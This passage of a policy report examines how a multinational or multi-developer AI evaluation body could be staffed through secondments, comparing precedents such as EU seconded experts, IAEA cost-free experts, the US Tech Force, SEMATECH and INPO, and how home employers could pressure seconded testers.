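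The network still relies heavily on its members' own staff. It has ten members and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a separate paper on an open question, such as how much evaluators should disclose. This is an inexpensive way to share knowledge without anyone changing employer, but it doesn't give the network a team that could test a model at short notice.

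Even light cooperation takes up experts' time. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and several other groups all need time from the same small community of government experts. A permanent core would do some of the organising for them, but its technical staff would probably come from that community too.

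The host of the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on advanced AI and its risks, has less control. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, which organises the work. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and independent experts write it and decide what goes in. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The British government can therefore support the project without controlling the final text. Limiting the host's control is easier for a review of mostly public research than for an evaluation body, whose host might also run the computers that hold competitors' secrets.

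### How a multinational AI partnership would find staff

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that countries with substantial AI expertise, other than the United States and China, form a partnership to build frontier models. The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than the number of member countries, so that each site has enough researchers.

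The partnership would recruit many of its staff by persuading leading researchers to return home, offering them high salaries, powerful computers and a public mission. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many the partnership could hire, because it includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return. Highly cited researchers also may not know how companies trained their latest models.

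Members could contribute people, computing power or data instead of money, and might receive rights to use the models in proportion to what they gave. Appointed leaders would run the project day to day under the oversight of member governments. This arrangement should avoid the long negotiations that have slowed some earlier collaborations. The proposal doesn't specify which country would fill which posts.

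An evaluation body could borrow the idea of strong appointed leaders. Contributions of staff are similar to NATO's system of agreed posts. The body should be more careful about rewarding members in proportion to what they contribute. Giving the largest contributor the most influence over test results would defeat the body's purpose, even though giving it the most licences seems fair.

### A joint body with 60 posts

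Suppose a developer hosts a joint body with 60 posts and fills 36 of them, while four other developers fill six each. The host's share is 60%, close to Britain's at the ARRC. The table shows two ways to divide the same posts between the host and its four partners.

| Job | Total posts | Host's posts, plan A | Host's posts, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, who signs the reports | 1 | 1 | 0 |
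| Panel that selects the tests | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Running the tests | 24 | 8 | 13 |
| Interpreting results and drafting reports | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Computers and security | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Administration | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **60** | **36** | **36** |

Suppose the body is about to assess the host's newest model, and a biologist from one of the partners suggests a test that the model may fail. Under plan A, five employees of the host decide whether to use the test. If they use it, the host's director can still tone down the result before signing the report. The partners supply 24 people, including 16 of the body's 24 testers, but none of them can overrule either decision.

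Under plan B, each partner has one seat on the panel and one of them also supplies the director. The host can no longer drop the test on its own or rewrite the conclusion. The two plans differ in only five posts, a twelfth of the body, and the host has 60% of the staff in both.

Cutting the host's share of staff would do much less. If the host and each partner filled 12 posts, the host would have 20% of the staff, but it would still choose every test and sign every report if its 12 included the director and the whole panel.

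The panel's voting rule matters too. If the five seats followed each side's share of the staff, the host's 60% of the posts would give it three seats, enough to win every majority vote. The ARRC's participants use unanimity, which protects a NATO member from changes it hasn't accepted, but on a test panel it would let every developer block tests of its own models. A better rule might let each panel member add a fixed number of tests that the others couldn't remove.

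Plan B also has weaknesses. The partners compete with the host and could choose unusually harsh tests for its models. The director would sign reports on their own employer's models unless someone else signed those. The host would still fill 12 of the 14 posts in computers and security. Its staff could probably read competitors' results, and a slow queue on its machines could use up much of a short testing period. At least one of the partners' two people in that group would therefore need the authority to check who had opened which files.

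### Starting quickly and depending on the host

An existing core can help a joint body open quickly, but the body may still take years to become fully capable, as happened with the corps in Szczecin. Denmark, Germany and Poland signed their treaty in September 1998 and opened the headquarters a year later, building it around an older headquarters from Rendsburg in Germany. It did not pass its full capability test until November 2005. In 2014 the three countries decided to make it a rapid-response headquarters, which took until June 2017, according to the Bundeswehr.

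An AI body would have a much smaller job than commanding tens of thousands of soldiers, so it should be ready sooner. Even so, a host could probably open one within months, as Hassabis hoped, well before the combined team was good at its work. Early reports would mostly reflect the host's methods, because only its staff would be used to working together.

A committed host also gives a body continuity. When the ARRC moved from Germany to England in 2010, Britain agreed to cover most of the extra cost. Several equal contributors might have spent a long time arguing over how to split it.

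The same dependence makes it hard for a host to leave. Under the agreement that Ministru kabinets published, any ARRC participant, including Britain, can withdraw with 12 months' notice. If the headquarters closed, Britain would keep most of the remaining equipment. In the 60-post example, a partner that withdrew would take six people, while the host would take 36, along with the building and the computers. If the host left under plan A, none of the remaining staff would have selected tests or signed reports in the body, and only two would know its computer systems.

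The host's ability to leave gives it leverage even if it never does. A director about to publish a damaging report on the host's model would know that the host could close most of the body within a year. A longer notice period for the host would help, as would a rule that the body keeps copies of its tests and records. Partners could also supply deputies for the most important posts, so that someone would be ready to take over.

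A second or third framework organisation would better protect a joint body against the loss of any one of them. If one of the three countries left the corps in Szczecin, the other two would still have experienced senior officers there and a share in the jointly owned equipment. But shared control could slow decisions. Under the treaty published in Dziennik Ustaw, the three governments settle disputes by negotiating among themselves, with no outside judge. Negotiation may work for a military budget, but it would be a poor way to settle a disputed test result a few days before a model's release.

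## How does a secondment work, and who directs the secondee?

In the 60-post example, the four partner developers would lend the joint body 24 people. Each would answer to both the body and the developer that lent them. A secondment agreement divides an employer's usual powers between the two, and how it divides them determines which one the secondee has more reason to please.

### The terms of the agreement

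The table shows common secondment terms and who gains influence from each. The host is the organisation that borrows the secondee, here the joint body, and the home employer is the one that lends them.

| Term | Common arrangement | Who gains influence over the secondee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal employer | The home employer keeps the contract | The home employer, which can still dismiss the secondee |
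| Salary and allowances | The home employer pays the salary, and the host may cover living costs | Whoever can change the amounts |
| Length | Up to two years at first, with possible extensions | The home employer, if extensions need its consent |
| Daily direction | The host's managers assign the work | The host |
| Discipline | The host can end the posting, but only the home employer can demote or dismiss | Mostly the home employer |
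| Performance review | The host sees the work, but the home employer decides on raises | The home employer, unless it has to use the host's review |
| Intellectual property | The host owns what the secondee produces | The host |
| Confidentiality | The secondee must keep the host's secrets, even after leaving | The host, although it is hard to enforce after the secondee leaves |
| Early recall | Either side can end the posting, usually with notice | The home employer, especially if it needs no reason |
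| Right of return | The secondee gets back the old job or a comparable one | The secondee, who has less to fear from the home employer |

Whoever sets a secondee's pay has more influence over them than whoever funds it. A joint body could reimburse a developer for a secondee's full salary and gain no influence, because the developer would still decide on the next raise.

Performance reviews have a similar problem. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, aims to give its secondees regular feedback on their performance and conduct (EEAS, 2014). Feedback helps secondees do the job, but it affects their pay only if the home employer agrees to use it. If the body sends the developer a detailed review, that review may reveal what the secondee has been testing.

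The secondment agreement needs to specify who owns the secondee's work. Under their employment contracts, developers may own whatever their employees invent, so without a separate clause a secondee's new test could belong to the company whose model it is meant to examine.

The right of recall would let a developer remove a tester in the middle of an evaluation. Three months' notice would mostly prevent this, since it is about three times the 20 business days that AEF-1 gives as a common minimum for an independent evaluation.

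### The European Commission's seconded national experts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has long borrowed specialists from national governments. Under the *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), these seconded national experts must act only in the EU's interests. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone outside the Commission, including the government that pays them.

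The home employer keeps paying the salary and social security, and must certify that it won't cut the expert's pay during the secondment. The Commission adds living allowances. When the rules took effect in 2009, these came to €119.39 a day in Brussels, or about €3,600 a month, plus up to €673.67 a month for experts who had come from far away. The allowances give the Commission a little financial influence, because an expert who goes home early loses them.

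A first posting lasts six months to two years. Extensions can bring the total to four years, or six in exceptional cases. An expert who has served the full term must normally wait six years before returning.

The Commission also limits the power of its secondees. They assist permanent officials and cannot serve as middle or senior managers, even while their boss is away. They normally attend outside meetings as observers or alongside an official who is in charge. The Commission alone approves their results and signs any official documents. A similar rule in an AI body would let a secondee run a test and draft the findings, but someone with no developer to return to would sign the report.

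Before the secondment starts, the expert and the home employer confirm in writing that they know of no conflict with the planned duties. The Commission owns the expert's work and can object to a publication that would seriously harm its interests. The expert's duty of loyalty continues after they leave.

Home employers can still exert strong pressure by threatening to end a posting. Either the employer or the Commission can end one with three months' notice, and the employer can do so without notice if its "essential interests" require it. For a government, that might mean a national emergency. A developer could claim the same exception whenever a bad report threatened a major release.

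Under its 2008 decision, the Commission normally accepts experts only from public administrations and intergovernmental organisations, to protect its independence from private interests. It can make case-by-case exceptions for non-profit universities and research organisations, and for public bodies that get most of their funding from public sources and do less than half of their work in competition with others. The commissioner responsible for personnel can waive these conditions in exceptional cases but must regularly report the waivers to the rest of the Commission.

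The European Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026) still requires seconded national experts to come from a public employer, with exceptions only by special permission. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, therefore can't ordinarily take a tester on secondment from Google or OpenAI.

### Can American companies lend staff to the government?

The best-known US secondment law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, doesn't cover the private sector, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*. Federal agencies can use the act to exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits.

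The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) allows a nonprofit to take part if one of its main functions is providing services such as research or advice to governments or universities concerned with public management. A federal agency has to certify that the nonprofit qualifies. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR might therefore be able to lend staff to CAISI, the government's testing centre, but OpenAI could not.

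Assignments last up to two years and can be extended for two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, recommends that the side that benefits more normally pay more. The agreement should promise the secondee the old job back, or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority.

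Either side can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. It also ends automatically if the home employer dismisses the secondee. Agencies aren't supposed to offer secondees permanent jobs, since the programme is not meant to help people change careers. That rule reassures home employers that they won't lose their staff, but it also makes secondees more dependent on their home employers, because those who upset them can't count on the host for a job.

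It is hard to judge how well the programme works. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on it and didn't know how often agencies used it.

The Defense Department has a separate exchange that does accept companies' employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Public-private talent exchange*, the company pays the secondee's salary and benefits and cannot bill the government for them. Either side can end the posting at any time, for any reason, so the company has even more control than a home employer under the 1970 act.

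In return, the law bars a company's secondee from doing "inherently governmental" work and from seeing trade secrets or other confidential information commercially valuable to their own company. An AI evaluation body could hardly operate under that rule, because test results for a rival's unreleased model are that kind of information. A Google engineer could improve the department's software under these terms, but probably couldn't evaluate an OpenAI model.

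### The International Atomic Energy Agency's cost-free experts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has found a way to give borrowed experts access to secrets. Governments sponsor what it calls cost-free experts, though as Brookhaven National Laboratory points out, they are cost-free only to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Cost-free experts* describes three types of arrangement:

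- **Type A:** the government gives the IAEA the full cost of the expert, and the IAEA appoints and pays them. The expert works under the IAEA's own staff rules and may not take instructions from any government.
- **Type B:** the government pays the expert directly.
- **Type C:** the IAEA and the government share the cost.

Only type A experts can see information classified as "Safeguards Confidential", which includes what countries tell the IAEA under inspection agreements. Type A is the most common arrangement in the US programme. An AI body could copy the type A arrangement by letting developers fund experts but employing and paying them itself, at least when their work involved competitors' secrets. Developers would lose control of the experts' salaries, but they could still influence the experts through share grants and the prospect of a job afterwards.

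Type A experts at the IAEA cannot manage staff, set policy or make decisions. Those sponsored by the United States can take part in inspections but cannot act as inspectors or sign documents for the agency, according to the U.S. Support Program's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017). The programme asks both companies and national laboratories to nominate candidates, so a private company's employee can work at the IAEA with government sponsorship.

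The sponsor also keeps some influence. According to the IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), the government proposes at least three qualified candidates for each type A post and must agree to any extension. An expert who wants to stay for a third year therefore has a reason to keep the sponsor happy. The US programme also receives quarterly reports on its experts' tasks. The requirement to propose at least three candidates would be worth copying in an AI body, because a developer that could nominate only one person might choose the most loyal.

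| Rules | Who pays the salary | Longest normal stay | Can a company lend staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Home employer | 4 years | Only by a special exception |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Negotiated | 4 years | No |
| Defense Department exchange | Company | 4 years | Yes |
| IAEA, type A | IAEA, with the sponsor's money | 7 years | Yes, through a sponsoring government |

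### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, the US government opened a much wider route for technology companies' staff when the Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force. The programme aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers. It also takes experienced managers from about 30 partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and part of Google, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI.

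FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that about 500 engineers had started work in Tech Force as the programme neared the end of its first year. OPM planned to recruit more than 100 managers from the companies. Tech Force staff mostly modernise government computer systems. LawAI thinks evaluating AI models would also suit the programme, although it isn't among the listed projects.

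The US Tech Force's managers are the closest thing to developers' secondees. They become full-time federal employees on a government salary, usually while taking one or two years of unpaid leave from their companies. They can return to their old jobs and don't have to sell their shares, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which turn into shares in instalments, or "vest", as long as the employee stays. Federal law bans officials from receiving outside pay for their government work, which raised the question of whether a secondee's stock could keep vesting. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded in March that it generally could if it was awarded before the government work began, because it rewarded past work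 for the company.

The opinion is stricter about new awards. A grant during government service could be illegal in some circumstances, and companies should nominate people only after making any discretionary grants. A company also shouldn't give employees on government leave better benefits than it gives employees on comparable leave for other reasons. Under one leave arrangement in the opinion, the company would continue health insurance for up to 13 months but pause its retirement contributions.

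These rules stop a company from openly paying someone for what they do in government, but they don't make that person independent of the company. In the opinion's main example, the secondee's shares vest on the sole condition that the secondee stays employed by the company, so the company could still cut off the shares by dismissing the secondee.

The opinion is also a weak precedent for an AI evaluation body. It assumes that managers will stay out of any matter affecting their company and will work on separate technology projects rather than make policy. It covers standard share awards at large, publicly traded companies and does not address complications that might arise at start-ups. A tester in a joint body would have far more opportunity than these managers to affect their employer's business.

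Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports criticism of the arrangement. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been unacceptable in that administration. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, questioned where the new hires' loyalties would lie.

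An OPM spokesperson replied that the opinion provided clarity and would help the government recruit top talent. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had said at the launch that officials had worked through the conflict issues and did not expect them to deter recruits. Fortune (2026) reports that Kupor also promised safeguards, such as keeping people from the private sector out of government purchasing decisions.

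That would deal with the most obvious danger, a manager steering a contract to their own company. But it doesn't resolve Painter's objection about advice, and at the launch Kupor discussed whether conflicts would hurt recruitment, not whether they would affect decisions. In an AI evaluation body, a rule about purchasing would do very little, because the developers would have more to gain from a lenient test or a delayed report than from a contract.

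### Staff placed in the British technology department

Britain's technology department, which includes the AI Security Institute, has also taken in outside staff. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that senior staff from the Ellison Institute of Technology and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consulting firm, went to work there. Faculty, a British AI company, placed an employee in the department.

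In one unusual case, the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to the same job. The institute became the official's home employer, and a home employer usually has influence over a secondee's pay and career.

openDemocracy described this as a possible loophole in the rules that limit former civil servants' lobbying of old colleagues, and reported fears that the government was outsourcing AI policy. None of this proves that the secondees favoured their home employers. It does suggest that a joint body should treat a change of employer as a new appointment, with fresh conflict checks, even if the person never leaves their desk.

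### One secondee's year

Suppose an engineer, Karen Holt, works for an imaginary developer called Calder. Her salary is $300,000, and her bonus is usually about $60,000. She also has $800,000 in unvested shares, which vest in eight equal quarterly instalments. In January she starts a one-year secondment to a joint body, while Calder continues to pay her.

In February, Calder pays Holt last year's bonus for the work she did before leaving. Calder has little reason to punish her yet, since she has barely started testing models.

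In March, Holt's first $100,000 in shares vests. The vesting schedule is automatic, so Calder can't reduce the payment if it dislikes her work.

In May, Holt finds that a new Calder model will help users plan a cyberattack, and the body recommends delaying the model's release. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would keep her off this evaluation. She still has $700,000 in unvested shares and would usually lose all of them if Calder dismissed her. Few companies would retaliate so openly, because it would embarrass them and discourage other employees from accepting secondments.

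In July, Holt is a candidate for a promotion worth an extra $80,000 a year. Her manager at Calder says it is too hard to compare her with colleagues whose work he has seen. Because that may be true, denying her the promotion would be an effective way to punish her for the May report. Nobody could easily prove a connection between the two.

In September, Calder gives most engineers at Holt's level new shares worth $400,000, which vest over several years. It could leave Holt out because she is on secondment, or give her more than the others after she finds a serious flaw in a competitor's model. If the joint body were private, the restrictions on Tech Force managers wouldn't apply, so the agreement would need its own rule.

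In October, the joint body asks to keep Holt for another six months. Calder refuses, so Holt has to return in December whether or not she has finished her current evaluation.

When Holt returns to Calder in December, $400,000 of her shares have vested on schedule. Calder offers her a job with the same grade and salary as before, but on a team that maintains old products. If the agreement promises only comparable pay and seniority, this offer satisfies it, even though Holt has lost the chance to work on Calder's newest models.

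The following February, Calder decides Holt's bonus for the year she spent at the joint body. If Calder pays her nothing, she loses $60,000, and her manager can again say that he had no work to assess.

The bonus, the promotion and the new shares are together worth $540,000, counting only the first year of the raise. Calder can withhold all of it without breaking the contract or dismissing her. The joint body's strongest sanction is to end the secondment and send her back to Calder on the same pay.

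A better agreement could remove much of this imbalance. It could set Holt's bonus at her average for the previous three years and give her the median share grant for her level. Calder could also specify her return job before she left, including the team and its access to new models. Promotion would be harder to settle in advance, but a panel that excluded her old manager could decide it using the joint body's review, with details of confidential tests removed.

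## What happened when competitors staffed joint bodies in other industries?

From the late 1980s, competing American chipmakers seconded hundreds of engineers to SEMATECH, a research centre they ran together. American electricity companies have lent staff to a joint nuclear safety body since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. SEMATECH is the better guide to how rivals share staff and secrets, while the nuclear body is more useful for understanding how companies in one industry judge each other.

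### SEMATECH's members and money

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading producer of semiconductors. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments, responded by forming SEMATECH in 1987, three years after Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research. According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the consortium had a budget of about $200 million a year. Its members had to provide at least half, and the Defense Department paid the rest because it didn't want to depend on foreign semiconductors for its weapons.

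Each member of Sematech, the US chip research consortium, paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). These limits favoured the largest companies. A company with $3 billion in chip sales paid 0.5% of them, while one with $50 million paid 2%. Executives at smaller chipmakers, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

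Companies that paid more could generally send more people, and in September 1989 each member had between 3 and 27 secondees. This rule made sense in a research centre, where each secondee learned things for their employer. In an evaluation body, it would give the largest developer the most testers.

### The engineers on loan

SEMATECH wanted secondees, whom it called assignees, to fill half of its technical posts. By September 1989, 181 secondees held 51% of the positions in its operating divisions. Their share later rose to about 60% of technical staff, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Postings typically lasted two years, though some were as short as six months. Permanent employees normally handled finance, law and personnel.

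The member companies kept paying their secondees' salaries, and SEMATECH reimbursed the companies. The rotation was mainly meant to spread what the engineers learned. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) said they would carry technical and practical knowledge back to their companies. An AI evaluation body would mostly want to prevent this, because its secondees would be reading competitors' secrets.

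SEMATECH asked its members for people with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10% to 15% of their field, but it didn't always get them. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that the members, which were spending far more on their own manufacturing research than on SEMATECH, would not commit their best engineers.

GAO's evidence is more favourable. One company screened seven applicants for each one it sent for interview, and members' technical representatives later rated the secondees' quality as high or very high. But the representatives were partly rating their own companies' choices, and SEMATECH turned down only a handful of candidates. In a random sample of 20 secondees' files, 16 contained interview ratings, and ten of those had at least one rating of "outstanding". The companies seem to have sent good engineers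 but not consistently their best.

William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990, says in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that companies had to give engineers returning from SEMATECH a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition. Companies that didn't do so tended to lose their best people to competitors.

Most returning secondees seem to have been satisfied. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 who went home between June 1990 and May 1991, and almost all said they would accept the posting again. Thirteen thought it had been valuable or very valuable for their careers, and the other six were less enthusiastic about its career value.

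SEMATECH also promised not to hire a secondee permanently without the home employer's consent. Without that promise, companies would have been reluctant to send anyone they wanted to keep. In an AI body, the same promise would make secondees more dependent on their home employers, as a similar rule does for US government secondments.

### Trade secrets and the move to equipment

SEMATECH originally planned to build an advanced chip factory in Austin, Texas, and use it to improve manufacturing for every member. AT&T supplied a process for making memory chips, and SEMATECH's engineers got it to work. But AT&T considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the detailed production data with the other members, and those members had little to gain from improving the process further.

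Individual engineers were just as cautious. Spencer recalled one whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." A secondee who follows that advice provides labor but shares hardly any of the inside knowledge that justified borrowing her.

The companies also wanted different things from SEMATECH. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) that some expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The companies found it hard to improve a production line without running it at full volume, and SEMATECH was not allowed to sell chips.

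In 1989 SEMATECH began putting much more of its money into the companies that make chipmaking machines and materials. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes the change mainly to the chipmakers' reluctance to share their processes. GAO attributes it to an internal study which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of their advanced equipment from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. The two explanations are compatible, because better machines would help every member without any member having to reveal how it used them. By 1991 about 48% of the budget went to outside research, mostly by suppliers.

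The change shifted concerns about secrecy to the suppliers, who worried that their designs would leak to competitors. SEMATECH responded by running most of its equipment projects at the suppliers' sites and generally letting them keep any resulting intellectual property.

The closest precedent for a joint evaluation body staffed by competitors is the International 300mm Initiative, which SEMATECH set up in 1995 to prepare for larger silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Its 13 members came from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Staff on loan from the members filled about 90% of its technical posts, and one of their main jobs was to test suppliers' machines against common standards.

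So employees of competing companies can supply almost all the staff of a body that runs tests. But Intel and Samsung were customers for the machines they tested, and both lost money if a bad machine passed. Developers testing each other's models would not have that reason to want an accurate result.

AI developers could copy SEMATECH more directly by having their secondees build shared testing tools. They all need secure computers for evaluations and ways to tell when a model has recognised a test, and they could build both without revealing how they train their models. They might also find that they have less to hide than they think. GAO reports that many SEMATECH members discovered they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

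### SEMATECH's results

American chipmakers regained much of their lost market share in the 1990s, but it is hard to know how much SEMATECH contributed. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and the market had moved towards microprocessors, which Intel made.

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of Sematech members with that of other American chip companies, using data on 71 companies, six of which had been members. They estimated that membership cut a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or roughly $300 million a year across the members. They took the drop as a sign of efficiency, because companies that shared results no longer each had to pay for the same work.

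Their model helps explain why joint research can pay even when it doesn't perfectly suit any member. Suppose 14 equal members each contribute 1% of their sales, and the government matches the total. Each member then has access to a joint research budget equal to 28% of its own sales. If a dollar of joint research is worth as much to a member as θ dollars of its own research, the member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and save (28θ − 1)% of sales after paying its dues.

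With a saving of 1.4%, θ is about 0.09, so a dollar of joint research would be worth only nine cents to any one member. But each dollar of dues would replace $2.40 of the member's own research, or still $1.20 without the government's money.

The $300 million estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang reran the analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found substantial errors in the published results. One effect reported as about one percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added more companies and years, the estimates still tended to show lower spending but varied widely with the method.

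They put more weight on what the members did with their own money. After the government subsidy ended in 1996, the companies paid SEMATECH more than they had before, which is good evidence that the members who stayed found it useful. Three other members had already left by early 1993, complaining that it had shifted from developing better manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment makers.

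Some critics thought SEMATECH's members were using the consortium to help themselves. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress, objected to "kick-back contracts" in which money for equipment flowed back to companies that paid dues. SEMATECH said this was 4% to 5% of $160 million in contracts, or at most $8 million. That is a small share, but an AI body could do its members much larger favours without paying them, for example by choosing tests their models were likely to pass.

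### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO inspected 104 reactors, run by 26 companies at 66 sites, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

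The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator that licenses reactors and can shut them down. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as unique because the industry oversees it but has given it ample authority to press individual companies to change.

INPO has a permanent staff, and the companies lend it employees, typically for about two years. They also send managers and specialists, called peer evaluators, to join inspections of other companies' plants for a week or two. The permanent staff keep the methods consistent from one plant to the next, while the peer evaluators know how a plant runs today.

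A notice from IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union with members at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, describes one inspection. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks at the plant, following people from every group on the site as they worked. At a closing meeting, they named five strengths and two areas for improvement. The final report was due about a month later. The plant held a grade of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4.

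INPO gives its report to the plant's managers, and the NRC's staff can read it. INPO also shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know its grade. The public doesn't normally see the reports or the grades.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners jointly own, also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law requires the owners of every other large reactor to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own liability insurance.

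Claims Journal (2010) quotes Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy as saying that chief executives face real challenges from their peers over what they have done and how they will improve. It quotes another executive as saying that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately." The executives had an interest in praising a system that helped them avoid stricter regulation, but INPO's treatment of one plant suggests that the pressure could be real.

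### Joseph Rees and the Peach Bottom plant

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. Even a company with an excellent record therefore had a strong reason to care about the worst plant in the industry.

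Rees's account also shows the limits of peer pressure. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board for new leadership, and its two top executives soon left.

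INPO was tougher on the company than most regulators would have been, since the NRC doesn't usually push out chief executives. But INPO's private warnings had failed for years, and it prevailed only after the NRC had closed the plant. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC, because companies took INPO's criticism more seriously when they knew the government might act next.

By one common measure, American plants became much safer in this period. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it usually had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Because INPO's inspection reports are private, outsiders can't easily check whether plants improved most where INPO had been most critical.

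Joint inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had found the damage, which had built up over years.

### WANO and the Fukushima accident

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, the world's nuclear operators created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It sends teams of staff from other operators, often from several countries, to review members' plants. WANO has no single regulator behind it, so how much a bad review matters depends largely on the operator and its national regulator.

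Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when a tsunami struck its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. An investigation by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. WANO's reviewers could do little to make up for a regulator that didn't want to confront the company.

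WANO's reviews had also left out much of what mattered at Fukushima and had concentrated on preventing accidents through good day-to-day operation. After 2011 WANO expanded the reviews to cover emergency plans, the handling of severe accidents, and some features of a plant's design. It also decided to review every plant at least once every four years. In 2012 Japan's operators founded a new safety institute modelled on INPO.

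Peers have the same training and do the same work, so they can easily make the same assumptions about what is too unlikely to plan for. Secondees from AI developers would have this weakness too. A team of engineers from five developers might test a model very well for dangers that all five already worry about but miss one that none of them has considered. The body would need some people from outside the industry, such as biologists and security specialists, with enough authority to add their own tests.

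### How AI developers compare

The table compares the conditions in which SEMATECH and INPO worked with those facing AI developers.

| | SEMATECH | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivalry** | Many members sold competing chips | Low at first, because most companies served their own region | Intense, for customers, staff and investors |
| **Shared exposure to an accident** | Little; the shared threat was Japanese competition | Very high | High for a disaster, low for a smaller failure |
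| **Number of companies** | 14 at first | 26 in 2010 | Roughly five |
| **Secrecy** | Members guarded their manufacturing processes | Members share operating methods but keep grades private | Developers guard training methods and unreleased models |
| **Regulator** | No safety regulator; the Defense Department oversaw the programme | The NRC licenses plants and can close them | No US agency with the NRC's inspectors and licensing powers |

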